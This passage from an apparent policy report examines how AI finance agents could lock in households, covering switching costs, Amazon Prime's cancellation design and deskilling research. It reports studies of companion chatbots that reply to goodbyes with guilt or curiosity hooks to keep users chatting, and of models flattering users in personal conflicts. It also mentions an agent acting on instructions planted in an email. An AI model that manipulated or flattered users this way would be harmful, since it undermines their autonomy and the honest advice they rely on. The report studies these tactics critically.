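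Both warnings are forecasts, and the CMA itself describes a future of fully autonomous personal agents as highly uncertain. A household that has used an agent for six weeks would lose almost nothing by switching to another.

### What switching costs let a provider charge

Economists studied this kind of lock-in long before AI agents existed, in markets such as banking and computer software. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) showed that switching costs can let competing firms charge existing customers as much as if the firms had agreed to fix prices. The prospect of those profits also makes firms compete hard for new customers, so they often charge low prices at first and raise them later.

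Suppose the household would need eight hours to move the 40 payments to another agent, and it values that time at $25 an hour. It also faces a one-in-ten chance of a mistake that costs $1,000, such as a lapsed insurance policy. Moving therefore costs $200 in time and $100 in expected losses, or $300 in all. A rival offers an equally good service, and the household looks three years ahead.

If moving to a rival costs a household $300 and the household looks three years ahead, its current provider can charge up to $100 a year more than the rival before the household gains by leaving. Ignoring interest, this maximum is the cost of moving divided by the number of years the household looks ahead.

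| Cost of moving | Household looks 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 a year | $100 a year | $60 a year |
| $150 | $150 a year | $50 a year | $30 a year |
| $30 | $30 a year | $10 a year | $6 a year |

If an export file cut a household's cost of switching providers from $300 to $30, the extra amount its current provider could charge would also fall by nine-tenths. This would be true even if the household never used the file, as long as the provider knew it could.

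People too short of money to plan far ahead are easier to overcharge. A family worried about this month's rent may not put in effort it values at $300 to save $100 a year, however long the saving would last. The risk of a mistake also matters more to a household with $50 in the bank than to one with $5,000, because the poorer household could not cover a $1,000 loss.

The household can also keep paying the extra charge for longer than the three years it considered. After a year, it looks three years ahead again, weighs another $300 of savings against $300 of trouble, and stays. If it does this every year, leaving never looks worthwhile, but after nine years it has paid $900 more than the rival's customers, three times what it would have cost to leave.

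The same arithmetic limits how much a provider can charge. In the earlier example, a company raised its fee from $10 to $30 a month. If rivals still charge $10, staying costs the household an extra $240 a year, or $720 over three years. It should leave, since it would recover the $300 cost of moving in fifteen months. The company could raise its fee only to about $18 before leaving would save the household money over three years. It could keep customers at $30 only if moving cost them much more or they didn't compare prices.

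If the company gave the household a free first year to win its business, the later charges may only recover that discount. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, accept that competition for new customers sometimes makes up for high prices later. They conclude that it more often falls short, because switching costs weaken competition overall and protect established firms. They cautiously favour policies that make rival products compatible. An early discount also doesn't improve the household's position in year four, when the company can still choose its terms.

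### Exploiting what a customer has already invested

A related problem, hold-up, arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other party then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave the example of a printer who installs a press to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day, when the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the printer will still accept.

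A household puts work into its agent by correcting it, explaining the family's preferences and connecting accounts. If the results cannot be transferred to another company, most of that work is lost when the household switches. The current company can then ask for something in return for continuing the service, up to the value of what the household would lose by leaving. It could ask for money, or for consent to use the family's spending records in advertising.

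An AI system that manages a household's money can demand much more when the household has little time to respond. Leaving costs about $300 with sixty days' notice but could cost thousands if the mortgage is due on Monday. A long notice period therefore protects people even if the price is unregulated.

Customers who expect a company to exploit them later will entrust less to its agent now. A cautious family might never tell the agent its preferences or let it handle more than three bills, and the company would lose business. This gives companies a reason to offer export voluntarily, since an easy exit is more convincing than a promise of fair treatment. The incentive is strongest while a company is trying to win customers and may fade once it has them, so a right to export is worth more if the company cannot withdraw it.

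A written contract can fix the price and still leave gaps, because a household in 2026 cannot list every permission a company might ask for in 2029. The printer could avoid the problem by working only for customers who owned their own press. The nearest equivalent for a household is to keep its own list of payees and instructions in a form any agent can read.

### Needing an agent and needing this one

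A person can need an AI agent to manage their money and still be free to leave any particular one. Someone who is blind may need software to read bills aloud, but if five companies offer it and records can be moved between them in a minute, no single company can impose harsh terms. Another person could easily pay bills by hand but stays with one company because it holds the only copy of ten years of tax records. This second person is more exposed to a single company's demands, despite needing the service less.

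In the example of the 40 payments, the household could switch to a rival or do the work by hand, and each option limits what the current provider can charge. The rival's fee is $120 a year, so with $300 in switching costs the current provider can charge up to $220. If the household could do the work by hand in three hours a month, at $25 an hour, that would cost $900 a year. This second limit hardly matters while rivals compete, but it becomes important if they all raise their prices together, for instance because they run on the same company's model and that company raises its price.

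A household that has lost the skill to manage its bills can no longer respond to a price rise by doing the work itself. It may not notice this for years, because competition between agents keeps the price low. Data portability would not restore the option, since even a perfect export file only helps someone who has another agent to give it to. Rules that help people switch agents therefore solve a different problem from measures that keep a manual alternative open.

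### Whether agents will make it easier to leave

The best argument against worrying about lock-in is that agents could reduce people's dependence on their banks by more than they increase dependence on AI companies. The CMA lists switching providers among the chores that agents could take over, and expects the people with the least time or confidence to gain most.

A household with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% gives up about $640 a year if it could earn 3.3% elsewhere. Over three years that comes to $1,920, far more than it should cost to move, so high switching costs alone cannot explain why the household stays. It probably hasn't looked for a better rate. An agent that checked rates every week would solve that problem, and if the company that owned the agent then charged $100 a year more than a rival, the household would still be $540 a year better off.

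Bank shares came under pressure in September 2026 after Muse topped the app download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. JPMorgan has since begun testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. If it works well, some customers may get a better return without changing banks.

Agents could also make other agents easier to replace. A new agent with read-only access could go through a year of bank transactions, find all 40 regular payments and draft a list for the family to check. It would not recover their preferences, but it could save them most of the eight hours.

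If switching were easy, thousands of agents could move deposits on the same day and cause a run on a bank. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego raised this danger at a hearing in November, and that the nominee would not commit to specific safeguards. Mills thinks agents that constantly move money could, in theory, change how firms price savings and insurance. Regulators may not want to remove all the friction that keeps customers in place, because some of it also keeps banks stable.

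An AI agent can make it easier for a household to leave its bank but harder to leave the agent's owner. This happens when banks let the agent move money between them but the household cannot take the agent's records and memory elsewhere. The household can then change banks in an afternoon, but it needs the same agent to do so. If banks block outside agents, as several large US banks now do, the household remains tied to its bank. It may also become tied to the agent, which still accumulates memory through read-only access.

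Both ties can also be loose. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to several assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Hong. Customers approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Customers can therefore switch assistants without moving their investments. Meta and the AI company Sierra are working on a shared protocol, called Poppy, for agents to identify themselves and obtain a customer's permission. If it works with every company's agents, it could make the task in the last row of the memory table easier. The family would still have to explain its priorities to the new agent, such as paying the school before the gym.

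## Pressure on users who try to leave: Amazon Prime and companion chatbots

A company usually designs the steps a customer must take to leave its service. Some of the effort is unavoidable, such as setting up 40 payments elsewhere. But a company can also add obstacles whose only purpose is to keep the customer, or run a chatbot that sends users pleas to stay. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of building such obstacles into its Prime subscription. Researchers have found such pleas in several popular companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support through conversation.

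### How customers cancelled Prime

Prime combines fast delivery with films, music and other benefits. It cost $14.99 a month when the FTC sued Amazon in 2023. Joining took one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, cancelling online meant going through a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", the title of Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the process page by page.

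To cancel Prime on a computer, customers opened the "Account & Lists" menu and chose the eleventh link in its third column. This took them to a membership page, where a "Manage Membership" button opened a short menu with "End Membership" as the last item. Clicking that opened the first of three more pages instead of ending the membership.

| Page | What the customer saw | What to click to go on |
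|---|---|---|
| First | A summary of the Prime services they had used, links to start shopping or watching, and buttons to keep Prime or get a reminder | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Second | A cheaper annual plan, discounts for students and people on benefits, a warning about what they would lose, and the same buttons | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third | Five options: get a reminder, keep Prime, pause it, end it on the renewal date or end it now | "End Now", or "End on" the renewal date |

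Cancelling Prime took at least six clicks on a computer or eight on a phone. Many of the other links and buttons took customers out of the process without ending their membership. People who had joined through Amazon's television devices could not cancel on them. Customer service staff could cancel a membership, but the FTC alleged that company policy required them to send callers to Iliad, the online cancellation process.

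Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents obtained by the news site Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. Ordinary switching costs cannot explain why anyone who wanted to leave would have stayed. If the six clicks took five minutes, they would cost about $2 at the $25 an hour used earlier for the household's time, while staying cost $15 a month.

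Confusion explains some of this. In December 2020 an internal working group told executives that customers had trouble finding where to start cancelling, and that some left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled. Someone who makes that mistake may go months without noticing a $15 charge among their other Amazon purchases.

The 14% may include people who weren't trapped but changed their minds after seeing the list of benefits, or took the cheaper plan. A better test is whether the people who stayed went on to use Prime. The FTC alleged that some people who started cancelling without finishing used no Prime services in the next thirty days, but the public version of its complaint omits the percentage.

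### What Amazon's executives knew

The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. In early 2021, a memo for a senior executive included the question "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" and the option of one-click cancellation for everyone. The two executives who had approved the memo made no changes. In March the FTC demanded information from Amazon, and within about two months the company had decided to change the process. It began a project to shorten Iliad in the European Union that spring, but didn't shorten it for US customers until 2023.

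The evidence about joining Prime is more detailed. Designers and researchers had warned since 2016 that people were signing up by accident, for example by clicking a button that offered free two-day shipping. In September 2020, Amazon made the price easier to see and added a clear "No thanks" button. Subscriptions fell, and executives reversed the changes. The FTC said Amazon's leaders did not object to clearer pages as long as subscriptions did not drop.

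If that account is right, Prime could have become confusing to cancel without anyone at Amazon wanting to trap customers. Executives only had to drop any design that lowered the number of subscribers. A finance assistant could become confusing to leave in the same way.

Amazon denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company and its executives had "always followed the law", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. The FTC chose which internal documents to quote, and no jury heard the full case.

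### The law and the settlement

The FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* explains that ROSCA allows automatic renewal only if a company clearly discloses the important terms beforehand, gets the customer's informed consent and provides a simple way to stop the charges.

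On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left it to the trial to settle whether Iliad was "simple". According to Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025), he found competing evidence. Customers had to confirm on three separate pages that they wanted to cancel, but Amazon pointed out that they could also contact customer service or use an online chat. Amazon settled on 25 September, the second day of the trial (Alston & Bird, 2025), so the court never decided whether Iliad was legal.

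Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refund money averages about $43 each, less than three months of fees. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) required automatic refunds of up to $51 for people who had joined through one of the disputed pages and hardly used Prime. Others could submit a claim, including light users who had tried to cancel and failed, or who had mistakenly accepted an offer to stay.

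Amazon must now give customers a clear button to decline Prime and show the price and renewal terms when they sign up. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, and customers must be able to do it through the same medium they used to join. The order doesn't ban offers to stay, so Amazon may still show a discount to customers who are cancelling if the process remains simple.

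### Cancellation rules in the US and the UK

The order covers only Prime in the United States. The FTC had also written a general "click-to-cancel" rule to make canceling any subscription as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, as Alston & Bird note. That left state laws and ROSCA's less specific requirement for a "simple" way to cancel, which the FTC enforces case by case. If the FTC adopts a new rule, that rule will replace the corresponding terms of Amazon's settlement.

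The UK has instead passed a law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which requires companies to let customers end a subscription without unnecessary steps and to remind them before it renews. In 2025 the government said these provisions would take effect in autumn 2026 at the earliest.

Rules of this kind would help a household stop paying for a finance assistant, but they would not require the company to hand over the household's list of payees or to keep making the mortgage payments while the household sets up a replacement.

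### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

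In the first five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, had none. This shows that an app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one example cannot show that the company's legal form was the reason.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 people in the US. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

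| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
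| Hints at something it has yet to tell | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The paper's figure of an increase of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages; even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The hint worked by making them curious, while anger led people to write more but not to stay longer. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people said again that they wanted to leave. In 43%, they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

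The hint is the most worrying tactic because it kept people longest without significantly increasing their desire to quit. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't seem to hold this against the app. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would probably keep the hint and drop the clingy messages.

Of these replies, the hint comes closest to manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, because it exploits curiosity without revealing its purpose. A chatbot that writes "No, you're not going" hides nothing, and it doesn't coerce the user, who can still press a button and leave. The same words could be coercive if they came from an agent with write access to the user's bank account, because that agent could hold back a payment.

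### Attachment and financial need

These tactics don't seem to depend on people growing attached to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people and found that it worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and neither is long enough for much of a bond. A finance assistant could probably use the same tactic by replying to a goodbye with a hint that it had noticed something odd about the user's pension.

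The study doesn't show that such a reply would make anyone keep a subscription or accept a higher fee. Ending a chat is a much smaller step than cancelling a service, and the participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Many people also leave a chat without saying goodbye, which gives the chatbot no chance to reply this way. Across three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, although the share was higher in long ones.

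Emotional attachment and financial need, which Manzini and colleagues call emotional and material dependence, also have different remedies. A usable copy of the records would greatly help someone who dislikes their finance agent but needs its list of bills, but it wouldn't help someone who is emotionally attached to a companion chatbot. A person who confides in a finance assistant about their debts could be dependent in both ways, and would then find it hard to leave even with a copy of every record.

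### Flattery as a reason to come back

A company has less need to make leaving difficult if its users want to stay, and one way to encourage that is to have its assistant agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study that appeared in *Science* in March 2026, examined how often AI models agree with users and how this affects people.

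The researchers first gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided the writer was at fault, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

Two experiments then compared a flattering AI with one willing to disagree. In one, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI's response to it, then answered questions as if they were the person involved. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

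| Effect of the flattering AI | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on their judgement were smaller when they discussed their own lives, which is the better guide to ordinary use. But a 25% increase in their confidence that they were right is still large for one conversation.

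Cheng and colleagues found a reason for reliance, in this report's terms, but did not show dependence. They measured whether people wanted to return after a single session, not whether they had become unable to get advice elsewhere. Dependence could follow if flattery damaged people's relationships with those they would otherwise ask. The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and its users were less inclined to apologise or make amends. The researchers did not follow participants long enough to learn whether they lost friends or advisers as a result.

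Suppose a user spends $4,000 of the savings they share with their partner on a motorbike, then asks a finance assistant whether that was reasonable. If the assistant answers "you work hard and deserve it", the user may feel justified and be less willing to talk to their partner, who is also the person most likely to notice if the assistant gives bad advice. The user can check flattery about money against their bank balance, but has no similar check on flattery about a quarrel. Even so, a bank balance doesn't show every loss, and Schwab's clients never saw the returns they had missed.

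This can happen without a company planning it. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people rate flattering answers more highly, so training can make a model more flattering. An assistant that questions the motorbike purchase might well get lower ratings than one that approves it. A company that follows its ratings has a reason to remove even the obstacles that help users.

### Telling protection from obstruction

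Some obstacles help users. For example, a finance agent might wait 24 hours before sending more than $5,000 to a new recipient. Phone fraudsters rely on haste, and the delay gives a victim time to ask someone about the payment. It also lets the user stop a payment that the agent started because of instructions planted in an email. A rule against every delay and extra click would ban this safeguard too.

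De Freitas and colleagues mention marketing research that distinguishes bad friction, such as pointless delays, from good friction, such as effort that leaves customers more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether friction is good, because people were also satisfied with flattery. More useful questions are who gains if the user gives up and whether the user can turn the obstacle off.

| Obstacle | Who gains if the user gives up | Can the user turn it off? | Assessment |
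|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour hold on large transfers to new recipients | The user, if the transfer was a mistake or a fraud | Yes, with a day's notice | Protective |
| Iliad's pages of offers and warnings | Amazon | No | Obstruction |
| One page before cancelling that lists the payments about to stop | The user, who can arrange them elsewhere first | No, but one click gets past it | Protective |
| A hint at unexplained news when the user says goodbye | The company | No | Obstruction |
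| A five-day "security review" before records go to a rival | Mostly the company | No | Probably obstruction |

Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process for Prime, also warned customers about what they would lose. Those warnings obstructed members who had already decided to give up the benefits, but a similar warning can protect a household that cancels its finance agent, which could lose its home insurance because nobody remembered the payment. A good cancellation process would stop the agent's fee at once but keep existing payments going for thirty days unless the household said otherwise.

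An obstacle that protects users may also benefit the company. A bank that has to refund fraud victims saves money when it stops a fraudulent transfer, and the delay isn't suspect for that reason. It would be suspect if the bank held transfers to competitors but let customers move the same sum into its own funds immediately. Records of what happened to held transfers also help show whether a hold is worthwhile. If 98 out of 100 users confirm a $5,000 transfer after the delay and the other two avoid a fraud, the hold has saved $10,000, or about $102 for each of the 98 users it inconvenienced. For $50 transfers, the same hold would save about $1 per inconvenienced user and would hardly be worth the trouble.

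If users can turn off a protection, a fraudster can tell a victim to do it. The hold should therefore start as soon as the user asks for it but end only a day after they cancel it. The user still makes the decision, but with time to think and nobody rushing them. Payments to existing recipients should be exempt, because the delay could otherwise cause a missed mortgage payment.

The off switch also has to belong to the person being restricted. A husband who controls the login to a couple's finance agent could put a hold on every transfer his wife makes and call it fraud protection. He could turn the hold off whenever he liked but she could not, so it would obstruct her.

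## Losing the ability to manage money oneself

A household can become unable to leave a finance agent even if the company behind it does nothing to make leaving difficult. An agent that works well takes over the decisions that used to give people practice. After some years, they may not know enough to do the work themselves or to judge whether the agent is doing it properly. Much of the long-run evidence on this loss of skill comes from couples, because one partner often handles the money for decades.

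### Couples in which one partner handles the money

*On a Need-to-Know Basis* (Ward and Lynch, 2019) examines how a couple's division of financial work relates to what each partner knows about money. According to Next Avenue, the researchers questioned about 275 people who were married, engaged or living with a partner. Each person reported how long the relationship had lasted and how much of the financial responsibility they had, then took a 13-question test of financial knowledge.

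Lynch told Financial Planning that in the first five years of a relationship, there was no statistical association between how much each partner knew about money and who was responsible for managing it. Derek Tharp, a finance professor who reviewed the study for financial planners, reports that responsibility was related to the demands on each partner's time and how much other household work they did.

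Among people with sole responsibility for the finances, those who had been with their partner longer scored higher on financial knowledge. Among people who shared responsibility equally, those in longer relationships scored slightly higher. Tharp and Financial Planning both describe a decline among people with no responsibility, while UT Austin (2018), Ward's university, describes stagnation. Ward and Lynch compared different people at different stages instead of testing the same people over the years, so their study can't show whether people with no responsibility forgot what they knew or never learned more. Tharp adds that those who take on all the finances may differ from those who take on none in other ways that affect what they learn.

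If delegation causes the gap, the gap seems to take more than five years to appear. The first AI agents with access to bank accounts are only months old, so nobody could yet have observed a similar gap among their users.

### How long catching up takes

*Aging and Strategic Learning* (Hsu, 2011) examines wives who would probably have to take over managing the household's money from their husbands one day. In a US survey of people aged 51 and over and their spouses, both partners in 224 couples judged 24 statements about subjects such as interest, shares, tax and inflation, and said how sure they were. Wives scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than husbands on average. If scores followed a bell curve, the average wife would have outscored about 36% of husbands. Only 16% of the wives said they knew more about the family's finances than their husbands did.

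The gap was smaller among wives who could expect to be widowed sooner, by 0.04 standard deviations for each year. At that rate, a wife with the average gap would need about nine years to catch up with her husband. Hsu estimated that about 80% of the wives would do so before their expected widowhood, which was 15 years away on average, according to life tables.

Hsu's main comparison was also between different couples, so the gap might have narrowed because older husbands' financial knowledge was declining. She adjusted for several tests of mental ability and then used a second survey that followed the same women from 2002 to 2010. As these women neared widowhood, they followed the stock market more closely and were more often right about its direction, which suggests that they were learning. But a wife who comes to know as much as her husband may still be badly prepared if he knows little.

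Hsu's model treats the delay as a sensible choice because it assumes that a wife gets no benefit from financial knowledge until her husband dies. In one calculation, Hsu also assumed that people value a benefit a year away at 97% of the same benefit now, and that 3% of unused knowledge fades each year. Learning something a year early is then worth about 94% as much as learning it when it is needed (0.97 × 0.97). The figure falls to 54% at ten years and 40% at fifteen. The 3% is an assumption, and neither this study nor Ward and Lynch's shows how fast an individual forgets.

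By the same reasoning, a household that expects its agent to last forever has no reason to learn to manage money. Wives know roughly when they will need the knowledge, but a household doesn't know when the company behind its agent will fail or triple its price. If it gets sixty days' notice, it won't have nine years to catch up. It could probably learn to pay 40 bills in much less time than that, since the wives had no deadline and were tested on far more than bills, but learning to judge a pension or a loan would take longer.

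Starting to manage money is harder in old age. *Age Related Change in Financial Literacy* (Best and Mooney, 2025) cites earlier research that found moderate declines in financial literacy over four years among people aged 60 and over, but not among younger adults. Hsu also describes her later work with Robert Willis on couples in which the partner who managed the money was losing mental ability. The other partner often took over only well after money problems had begun.

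### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help find adenomas. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then chose at random which examinations would use it, so doctors could not save the AI for their hardest cases.

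Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients with at least one detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show whether doctors' performance recovers. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted by Scientific American, that regular AI use can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully before they lost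 any knowledge. Someone who has stopped reading their bank statements could lose that habit just as quickly.

### Learning to code with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They randomly divided 52 software developers into two equal groups and gave everyone up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

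Developers who used AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, and AI did not make the work significantly faster. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI system's work. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

The results also depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six patterns.

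| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
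| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious developers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show how much anyone would know a year later, as Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells coding assistants, expects agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect, but this experiment did not test such agents.

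In an early trial run, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. This shows how hard it can be to get people to practise a skill when an easier method is readily available. It doesn't prove dependence, because the participants were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly.

### When the help disappears

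*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to the situation of a customer whose provider suddenly stops its service. Participants solved logic puzzles for money. One group had a machine's predictions to help with the first half, then lost them without warning, while another group worked alone throughout. The group that received help developed less skill, but this became visible only after the help stopped. Performance fell most among people who had trusted the predictions blindly.

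*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a later puzzle experiment in which people could request help only in the second of three rounds. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Some may have asked because they were already struggling, which would make the help look more harmful than it was.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews several more encouraging results. In one experiment, school students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better marks in mathematics practice but 17% worse marks in an exam taken without it, while students with a version that gave hints avoided that loss. In a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

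Yao's own study followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs improved about 6% less than average. Yao found no clear difference among those who had reached the contests. The contests may have selected people who used AI to practise harder, so the result does not prove that a ban on AI would protect skill.

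All this evidence is thin for such a common technology. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the largest records of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### What studies of financial decisions have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people manage money on their own after managing it with an AI system for a substantial period. Claims that finance agents will erode people's financial skills therefore rest on studies of couples, doctors, programmers and puzzle solvers.

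The closest study is *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026), a ten-week investment experiment in the UK in which participants started with £50. Some invested alone, some received advice from software, and some had software that invested for them unless they overruled it. By the last week, 38% of those investing alone had moved everything into cash, compared with 25% of those with advice and 0.4% of those with automatic investing. The researchers valued the benefit of automatic investing at almost £7.50 per person, or almost 15% of the starting amount.

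People with automatic investing also opened the investment page more often than the others, so they kept looking after handing over the work. On many of these visits, however, they only confirmed the software's choice, and they still had the software in the last week. An eleventh week without it would have shown whether ten weeks of good portfolios had taught them to build their own. *Do robots make us better investors?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, raises the possibility that working with a robo-adviser can help investors learn to manage their portfolios.

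Other recent studies measure different things. Choi's pension experiment measured how closely people followed advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) asked 285 US adults to judge financial advice and found that trust was the factor most closely associated with their intention to rely on it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) estimated from survey answers and simulations that following a chatbot's advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend, with larger emergency savings, more diversified funds and fewer shares as they age. Someone who currently does none of this could be clearly better off relying on AI, even if they learned nothing from it.

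### From fewer decisions to a higher cost of taking over

The household with 40 payments would probably lose its independence in stages. At first it makes fewer decisions. The agent renews the insurance and pays the gas bill, so nobody in the family compares policies or looks at the meter. The family then knows less, partly because they forget and partly because they don't notice when prices, products and tax rules change.

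They then become worse at checking the agent's work. If nobody remembers that the gas bill is usually about $90, a bill for $180 looks normal, and an agent that pays it appears to have done its job. Yao cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. An agent's good record can therefore lead people to check it less carefully and miss when it starts making mistakes. Losing financial knowledge can also affect the instructions people give. *AI Financial Advice* found that the advice varied with users' financial literacy and depended on what they asked, and someone who has forgotten what an early repayment charge is may not think to ask about it.

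Taking over again then becomes expensive. A family that has stayed in practice spends three hours a month doing the work by hand, which costs $900 a year. A family out of practice might need six hours a month in its first year and have an even chance of making one $1,000 mistake, bringing that year's expected cost to $2,300. If later years cost $900 again, the average over three years is about $1,370 a year. If all the agents raised their prices together, they could therefore charge this family about $470 a year more than one that had stayed in practice before doing the work by hand became cheaper.

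As leaving gets harder, the family becomes more likely to keep the agent, and so gets even less practice managing money. The company does not have to plan this, and the agent may serve the family very well. The family is in danger only if the company later uses its power or the service stops.

### Why nobody misses long division

People have safely given up many skills. Few adults could do long division quickly on paper, and hardly any are worse off for it, because calculators are cheap and almost always right. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can give up autonomy in one task to gain more elsewhere, which applies here too. Couples also benefit from specialising. In Ward and Lynch's study, the people who ran the finances alone had the highest scores, so a couple that splits every task equally may end up with no expert.

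Tharp adds that knowing little about finance is less dangerous for people who know where to get help and are confident enough to ask for it. A widow who can find a competent adviser may manage better than one who remembers a few facts about compound interest. Hsu makes a similar point, but says that even someone who delegates everything needs to know enough to choose a trustworthy helper and recognise when they are being cheated.

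Losing a skill becomes dangerous when no substitute for the helper is available, when errors go unnoticed, or when the helper's interests differ from the user's.

| Skill lost | Substitute if the helper fails | Would the user notice an error? | Who gains from an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Any other calculator | Often, with a rough estimate | Nobody |
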